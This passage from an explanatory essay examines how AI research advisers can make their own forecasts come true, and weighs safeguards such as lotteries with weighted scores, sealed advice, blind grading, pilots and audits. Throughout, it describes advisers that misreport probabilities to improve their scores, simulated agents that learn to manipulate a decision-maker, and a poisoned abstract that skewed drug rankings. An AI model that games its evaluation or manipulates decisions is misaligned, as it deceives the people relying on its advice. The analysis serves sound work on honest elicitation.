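The effect would not have to be large. Suppose two equally good papers would each have received 20 citations, and a recommendation from a widely used system brings one of them 10 more. Tong and colleagues accept a pair for training if the papers differ by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. These two differ by 10 citations, or 33%, so they would qualify. The next version of the judge would then be trained to rate the recommended paper as having more potential.

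This could happen without any model seeking influence, because the system would only be learning from accurate records, like the judge who keeps funding A. If one of Hudson's four routes also applied, the system might learn to recommend the papers whose citations it could raise most.

*MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) already presents a model that predicts a paper's citations over five years from its title, abstract and date. Li and Jacobson have put the model on a public website and suggest that such predictions could help people filter the literature and allocate resources. They also argue that a model that reads only the text is less vulnerable to prestige than citation counts are. The model is not told who wrote a paper, but it learned from citations that prestige had helped to produce.

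Li and Jacobson's experiment shows that a system can look much better when it is evaluated by its own standard. They had a language model generate 32 research proposals at a time and used MIRAI to pick the best. In a rival version, a language model picked instead. When MIRAI compared the winners, it judged its own choice better 96.3% of the time. A language model from a different company favored the rival's choice by 62% to 22%, with the rest tied. Li and Jacobson point out that MIRAI's result follows almost automatically from how it chose the proposals, and that the two language models may also favor similar proposals. A developer who relied only on MIRAI's judgment would have concluded that MIRAI was nearly always the better selector.

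AI readers could speed up the second step, since the experiment with an economics journal's papers found that they follow popularity counts. Prizes might too. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found prize-winning topics attract 37% more new researchers. Its benchmark tests whether AI models can predict awards, citations, patents, media attention and the use of code, data and models. After training, a small model chose correctly in 68.5% of pairs on average, and in 83.7% of pairs about awards.

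Zhu and colleagues warn against using such models to decide funding, hiring or promotion. Under Goodhart's law, which they cite, a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. Researchers might choose their topics and wording to suit the model, which could distort research and reduce its variety. Models may also inherit historical biases towards certain fields and institutions. The team recommends using predictions only to help people explore the literature, but a tool that influences what people read can also affect what they cite.

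### When many advisers agree

A single laboratory's mistake matters less if other laboratories make different choices. AI advisers could weaken this protection by giving every laboratory the same recommendations. Trehan and Chopra tested eight models on 80 pairs of directions, each pairing a direction recommended in a paper with an alternative. Individual models consistently rejected the recommended direction in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and different models often rejected the same recommendations. At least one model consistently preferred the alternative in 45 pairs, and at least four models did in 24 of those.

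Most of these preferences persisted when the question was reworded. The models often favoured scaling up a method or applying it more generally over improving it or putting it to practical use. Trehan and Chopra caution that they did not adjust for how often each kind of alternative was offered. The models may also have been right, since the authors' recommendation was not necessarily the correct answer. But if eight laboratories each consulted a different model and followed its advice, the direction the models favoured would get the staff, and its rivals might never be properly tested.

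AI-generated ideas are also less varied than human research. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (May 2026), Tang and Yang analysed 219,655 ideas from five agent designs and five language models across 155 research areas. They converted each idea and each human paper into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the average distance between items in the same area. The average was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for the human papers. The AI ideas were more tightly clustered in 11 of 12 broad fields, with mathematics the exception.

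Using several systems did not restore the variety. Ideas from different language models were on average 0.570 apart, still closer together than the human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the five papers each system started from (a distance of 0.322) than later human papers that cited at least one of the five (0.410). The study's design may explain part of this second gap, because the human authors had read many more than five papers and could cite one of the five in passing. However, the agents could search for more literature and were instructed to be original.

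Tang and Yang also found that the agents' ideas resembled papers that were cited less than later human work. Training on citations might correct this, but it could also push every system towards the same few popular areas. Neither of the projects that trained on citations measured whether its ideas became more alike.

No study appears to have shown the full loop in a deployed research adviser. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on AI in research and peer review. They found that later AI systems already learn from papers, reviews and citations, and some use what they learn to filter or generate ideas. In one experiment they describe, a single malicious abstract substantially changed how a medical database ranked drugs for diseases. But nobody had traced a particular AI-influenced paper or review into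 a named later system and then shown that the system's output changed another paper, review or publication decision. Wang and colleagues consider Tong and colleagues' work a more direct path from the scholarly record to new research than earlier systems, although other language models did most of the evaluation of the resulting ideas.

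## Judging advice apart from its influence

A forecast that affects funding is hard to score, because the laboratory sees results only from the direction it funded. Hudson's relative scoring avoids this problem, but it needs at least two forecasters who know the same things. A laboratory with one adviser has to change something else, such as how it chooses a direction or how it grades the results.

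### Choosing at random

Suppose the head draws lots, giving the direction with the better forecast a 90% chance of funding and the other a 10% chance. After the results arrive, the laboratory divides the adviser's accuracy score for the funded direction by the chance that direction had of being funded. If the 10% direction was funded, its score is therefore multiplied by ten.

That direction comes up only a tenth of the time, so on average it counts as much as if the laboratory had funded and scored both directions:

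0.9 × (score for the favourite ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for the other ÷ 0.1) = the sum of both scores.

The adviser can still influence which direction is the favourite, but it gains nothing by doing so. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an adviser could improve its score by understating the better option's chance of success. With the lottery and the division, its expected Brier loss is 0.44 if it is honest and 0.53 if it lies. With the lottery alone, lying would still give the lower expected loss, 0.20 against 0.24, because the lie makes the more predictable option the likely choice.

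*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) works out which scoring rules reward honesty when a decision-maker chooses in this way. Chen and colleagues later proved that every option must have some chance of being chosen, apart from rare exceptions when there is only one expert. Experts have no reason to be accurate about an option that nobody will try. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students have reason to prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

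Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested the idea on simulated agents that received private clues about two urns and advised a decision-maker on which to pick. When the decision-maker chose at random, with some chance of picking either urn, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When it always picked the urn that looked best, the agents learned to manipulate the decision-maker, though its decisions were still often surprisingly good.

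For directions A and B, the lottery lowers the laboratory's expected successes only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.89 per round if B is the favourite. Over many rounds, the judge would also see how each direction does with and without funding. But the head has to accept the result of the draw, even when it commits eight researchers to three years on the direction that looks worse. If everyone knows that the head will overrule such a draw, that direction has no real chance of being funded, and the adviser can again say anything about it.

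The scores also become very noisy when the laboratory rarely funds A. Suppose the adviser says that A has a 40% chance of success with funding when the true figure is 60%. This worsens its score by 0.04 per round on average, however often the laboratory funds A. That difference reaches twice its standard error after about 200 rounds if the laboratory funds A half the time, about 1,000 rounds if it funds A 10% of the time, and about 10,000 at 1%. An AI system in training would need a similar amount of experience to learn that the lie worsens its score.

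Large multipliers also mean large penalties, which someone has to collect from the forecasters. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes a market in which forecasters buy securities that pay more when the decision-maker takes an unlikely action. The purchase price covers a forecaster's largest possible loss up front.

Finally, the method needs what Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance, meaning that once the laboratory has made its choice, the forecast has no further effect on the result. Research could easily violate this condition. If good researchers leave a funded project after reading that it has a 30% chance of success, the forecast has helped make itself true, and dividing by a probability does not correct for that. The laboratory could withhold the forecasts from the people who do the work.

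### Lotteries at research funders

Several funders already use chance to award grants. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), most of them set a minimum standard and draw at random from the proposals that meet it. The Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand have done this. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a description of how the Swedish funder Formas used partial randomisation in a 2025 programme.

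The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants since 2022 by lottery among applications that meet its standard. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 per round, and that about 60% met the standard each time. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards of up to £10,000, and 19% of applicants succeeded. If 60% again met the standard, each qualifying application had roughly a one-in-three chance.

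These results concern who applies and who wins. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and a three-year trial was too short to judge the research. Only luck separates the winners from the losers who met the standard, so comparing their research later would measure the resource effect more cleanly than the studies of narrow winners and losers, though only for small grants to individual researchers. The comparison will not show whether the assessors were right to exclude the other 40%, who had no chance of winning.

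*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes two variations on a funding lottery. Reviewers can choose excellent proposals to be funded without entering the lottery, or the funder can give more tickets to proposals with better reviews. The second variation, a weighted lottery, is closest to Chen and Kash's method. If every proposal got at least one ticket, the funder could score its reviewers' forecasts for the winners and divide each score by that winner's chance of being drawn. The British Academy's lottery had other aims, mainly a simpler and more transparent process and less work for assessors.

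*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* objects that a simple lottery can fund a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better. A lottery over all the rejected conference papers that Wang studied would also have wasted what the reviewers knew. Wang cites a Swiss proposal to draw lots only among proposals so close to the funding line that their ranking is uncertain. This limits both problems, but it doesn't test the funder's more confident judgments.

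### Sealed advice

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested another solution for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle answers every question, but a random process sometimes hides the answer before anyone reads it. The developers reward the system only for its accuracy in those hidden cases, where the answer cannot have influenced what happened. An ordinary proper score then rewards honesty. Since the system does not know which answers will stay hidden, it does best by answering every question as if nobody would read the answer.

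A laboratory could have its adviser submit every forecast in a sealed envelope. In a randomly chosen tenth of the rounds, the head of the laboratory would decide without opening the envelope, and the laboratory would score only the forecasts from those rounds. Della Penna's list of situations in which ordinary proper scoring works similarly includes decisions made before anyone reads the advice.

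Sealing the forecast removes the adviser's power to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, such as the three in the S-shaped example. Suppose that funders who see no forecast act as if they had read one of 50%. The direction then succeeds 47.6% of the time, so 47.6% is the only honest sealed forecast. That forecast is accurate if nobody reads it, but if funders open the envelope and act on it, the success rate falls to 44.6%.

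Conditional forecasts avoid this mismatch, because the adviser says how each direction would do if funded. But if the head would always choose A without advice, the laboratory never scores the adviser on B, so the problem of the untested rival returns. The head could toss a coin between A and B in the sealed rounds, which would also avoid the tenfold scores. If the head would otherwise always fund B, this would reduce expected successes by 0.05 in each sealed round, or 0.005 per round overall.

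An adviser's record in sealed rounds may still be a poor guide to its advice in the others. A head who can choose which decisions to seal will probably pick small ones, unlike those on which the advice matters most. Sealing also does little to remove the adviser's influence if the head consults a second copy of the same AI system, which would probably give the same advice. And if one decision in ten is sealed, a funder that makes 200 decisions a year could score its adviser on 20 of them, but a laboratory that makes one every three years would score its adviser only about once every 30 years.

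Sealing the forecasts removes only the adviser's own influence. The direction the head funds in a sealed round still gets eight researchers and the benefit of the laboratory's reputation. A good record on sealed forecasts therefore shows that the adviser can predict how supported directions turn out, including any praise they get only because they are supported.

### Keeping the adviser out of the grading

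Della Penna's plan for keeping advisers out of their own evaluations comes with an exact condition. It concerns the label that determines the adviser's pay, meaning the grade that the laboratory gives the outcome, such as "working system" or "no working system". Honest advice is the adviser's best strategy if

*m* > *D* + 2*L*ε.

Here *m* is the margin for honesty, the least expected score the adviser would lose by lying if nobody had tampered with the grading. *D* is the most it could gain from changing the decision, apart from its pay. *L* is the most the label can change its pay, and ε, the leakage, is the maximum distance between the probabilities of the actual labels and those from a clean grading process.

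Suppose *D* is 0.1, *L* is 1 and ε is 0.05, so the chance that the laboratory records a success may be wrong by up to five percentage points. The margin must then exceed 0.1 + 2 × 1 × 0.05, which is 0.2.

The factor of 2 arises because leakage can lower the reward for honesty and raise the reward for lying at the same time. Suppose a clean process would record success half the time, but slightly lenient graders record it 55% of the time. An adviser that receives 1 for guessing the label correctly expects 0.55 for predicting success and 0.45 for predicting failure. It gains 0.10 by predicting the outcome the graders already favor, without influencing them.

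A margin of 0.2 is demanding. Under the Brier score, an error of 20 percentage points adds a penalty of only 0.04 on average, and the penalty reaches 0.2 only when the error is about 45 points. The condition therefore guarantees that the adviser will not describe a direction with a 20% chance as having a 70% chance, but it does not rule out smaller lies. Multiplying the adviser's pay by ten would extend the guarantee to lies of more than 33 points. Also reducing the leakage to 0.005 would extend it to lies of more than 14 points.

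The laboratory can reduce leakage by using an expensive, clean grading process in some cases, chosen at random. The adviser's report must not affect which cases are chosen. If the margin were 0.18 in the original example, the laboratory would have to use this process in more than 20% of cases. Della Penna also warns that labelling two calls to a language model "decision" and "evaluation" does not separate them if the evaluating model reads the adviser's report or a summary of it.

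The method fails if the head always follows the advice and sees only the chosen direction's result. The adviser's recommendation then determines which direction the graders grade. Even if the graders are perfectly fair and have never seen the report, so that ε is zero, the label still depends on the advice. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the margin for honesty is about −0.06 under the Brier score, and better grading cannot make it positive.

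Della Penna acknowledges this limit and relies on other methods, including random choice and Hudson's scoring, to create the margin. Separate grading can then protect the margin from tampering.

### Forecasting a private pilot

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, separate the scoring of advice from its influence without random choice. In their basic version, the decision-maker has some private evidence about the options, and experts forecast what that evidence shows. She scores their forecasts against it, then chooses the option that looks best. The evidence already exists, so her choice cannot change it. In their simulations, agents trained this way performed about as well as a model that had all the agents' information.

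The laboratory could run a small pilot of each direction and seal the results before consulting the adviser. It could then score the adviser against them within months, and neither the eight researchers nor the publicity that follows an endorsement would affect the score.

The incentive is weaker, however. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, a good option produces a favourable signal two thirds of the time and a bad one does so a third of the time. An adviser that thinks a direction has an 80% chance of being good should then forecast a 60% chance of a favourable pilot. To make that 80% look like 60%, it only has to lower its pilot forecast to 53%. This worsens its expected Brier score by about 0.004, compared with 0.04 for the same lie about the direction itself.

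The pilot's results also have to indicate how the direction would do at full scale. If expert review needs a critical mass of researchers, an honest adviser would correctly forecast that a small pilot will fail, and the head might wrongly count that forecast against the direction.

### Tests fixed before the money arrives

A laboratory that makes one large decision every few years can at least define success beforehand. Before choosing between tools and expert review, its head could write a set of biomedical questions, keep them sealed, and specify how much better than the existing agents a new system must do on them after 18 months. People who had no part in the decision would grade the answers without knowing which system produced them. If the funded system missed the target, the researchers would switch to the other direction.

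Blind grading and criteria fixed in advance mainly prevent inflated measures. Graders who do not know which answers came from the endorsed direction cannot favour it, and a head who has come to like what the tools do well cannot change the criteria to suit them. The test can still be biased, because questions about finding and citing papers would favour the tools, while questions that require judgment would favour expert review. Both advocates should therefore see the criteria and have a chance to object before the head decides.

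Abandonment criteria also make it easier to stop funding a direction. Schweiger and colleagues note that communities of scientists and organisations may keep defending fruitless ideas on which they have built careers. A judge who switches after any failure leaves A after seven and a half years on average, while the judge who also waited for B to succeed without funding takes more than 37. But the first judge also leaves B whenever it fails, and so funds B only two thirds of the time in the long run. Requiring two failures in a row would raise that to 77%, but would lengthen the average wait before leaving A to about 26 years.

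A fixed date can also be too early, as the British Academy found with its three-year trial. Passing the test does not show that the laboratory chose the right direction, because the rejected direction is never tested with the same support.

### Funding the runner-up

The head could give part of the budget to the direction that lost. Suppose success rises in proportion to funding, and A gets three quarters of the money and B the rest. A then succeeds 47.5% of the time and B 35%, so the laboratory expects 0.825 successes, compared with 0.80 if it funded only A. If B were the favourite and got the larger share, the laboratory would expect 0.025 fewer successes than if it funded only B.

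The small project provides little evidence, though. If B's success rate with full funding were only 60%, it would succeed 30% of the time with a quarter of the money. A success is therefore only 1.17 times as likely if B's full-funding rate is 80% than if it is 60%. When comparing the two results, the head would also have to remember that B had a third of A's money.

The split may be more useful as insurance than as a test. Moving researchers to a new topic is expensive, so having a small team that already knows expert review would make it easier to switch if the tools failed their test. But a team below the critical mass might be a worse test than none, because its failure would look like evidence against the research direction.

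### Auditing the adviser

The laboratory could also investigate whether the adviser said what it believed. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an expert whose forecast changes the probability of an event and who may be penalized after an audit. The audit is more likely to catch a large lie than a small one. If the adviser is a human institution, an investigator might find the lie by obtaining internal documents.

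Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and an expert's forecast moves that chance a fifth of the way towards the forecast. Under the Brier score, the expert does best by forecasting about 77%. If the expected penalty from an audit equals the square of the gap between the forecast and 70%, the best forecast falls to 72.5%. If the penalty is five times as large, it falls to 70.7%. Chan proves that, under any strictly proper score, no penalty removes the exaggeration completely unless the event's chance is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%.

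In Chan's model, the remedy is to pay the expert a fixed salary instead of paying for accuracy. The expert then gains nothing by making the event more predictable, so the only remaining incentive is to avoid the audit penalty, and honesty does that best. But the auditor needs some way to recognise an honest forecast. Chan notes that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. A developer could subtract the penalty from an AI system's reward during training, but would still have to find out what the system believed.

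### What each method blocks

Endorsing a research direction can be self-fulfilling because it produces real results, inflates the measure of success, or leaves the rival direction untested. The methods address different parts of this problem.

| Method | Real results due to support | Inflated measures | Untested rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice with divided scores | Shows them for every direction | No protection | Tests every direction eventually |
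| Sealed advice | Removes the adviser's part in them | Removes the adviser's part in them | Helps only if sealed choices vary |
| Separate grading | No protection | Blocks tampering by the adviser | No protection |
| Private pilots | Keeps them out of the adviser's score | Keeps them out of the adviser's score | Gives the rival a small trial |
| Preset tests with blind graders | No protection | Blocks most of them | No protection |
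| Funding the runner-up | Shows them if the runner-up gets enough support | No protection | Tests the runner-up |
| Audits | Discourage forecasts meant to cause them | No protection | Discourage false pessimism about the rival |

Almost any laboratory can use preset tests and separate graders, but a judge who adopted only these would measure A's 60% success rate more honestly and continue to fund A. Nobody can discover that B is better until somebody gives B comparable support. A large funder can do this by lottery, combined with sealed advice, because it makes hundreds of decisions and can tolerate some mistakes. The laboratory's head makes one decision every three years, and would probably learn more from another group that had backed expert review than from any way of scoring the adviser.
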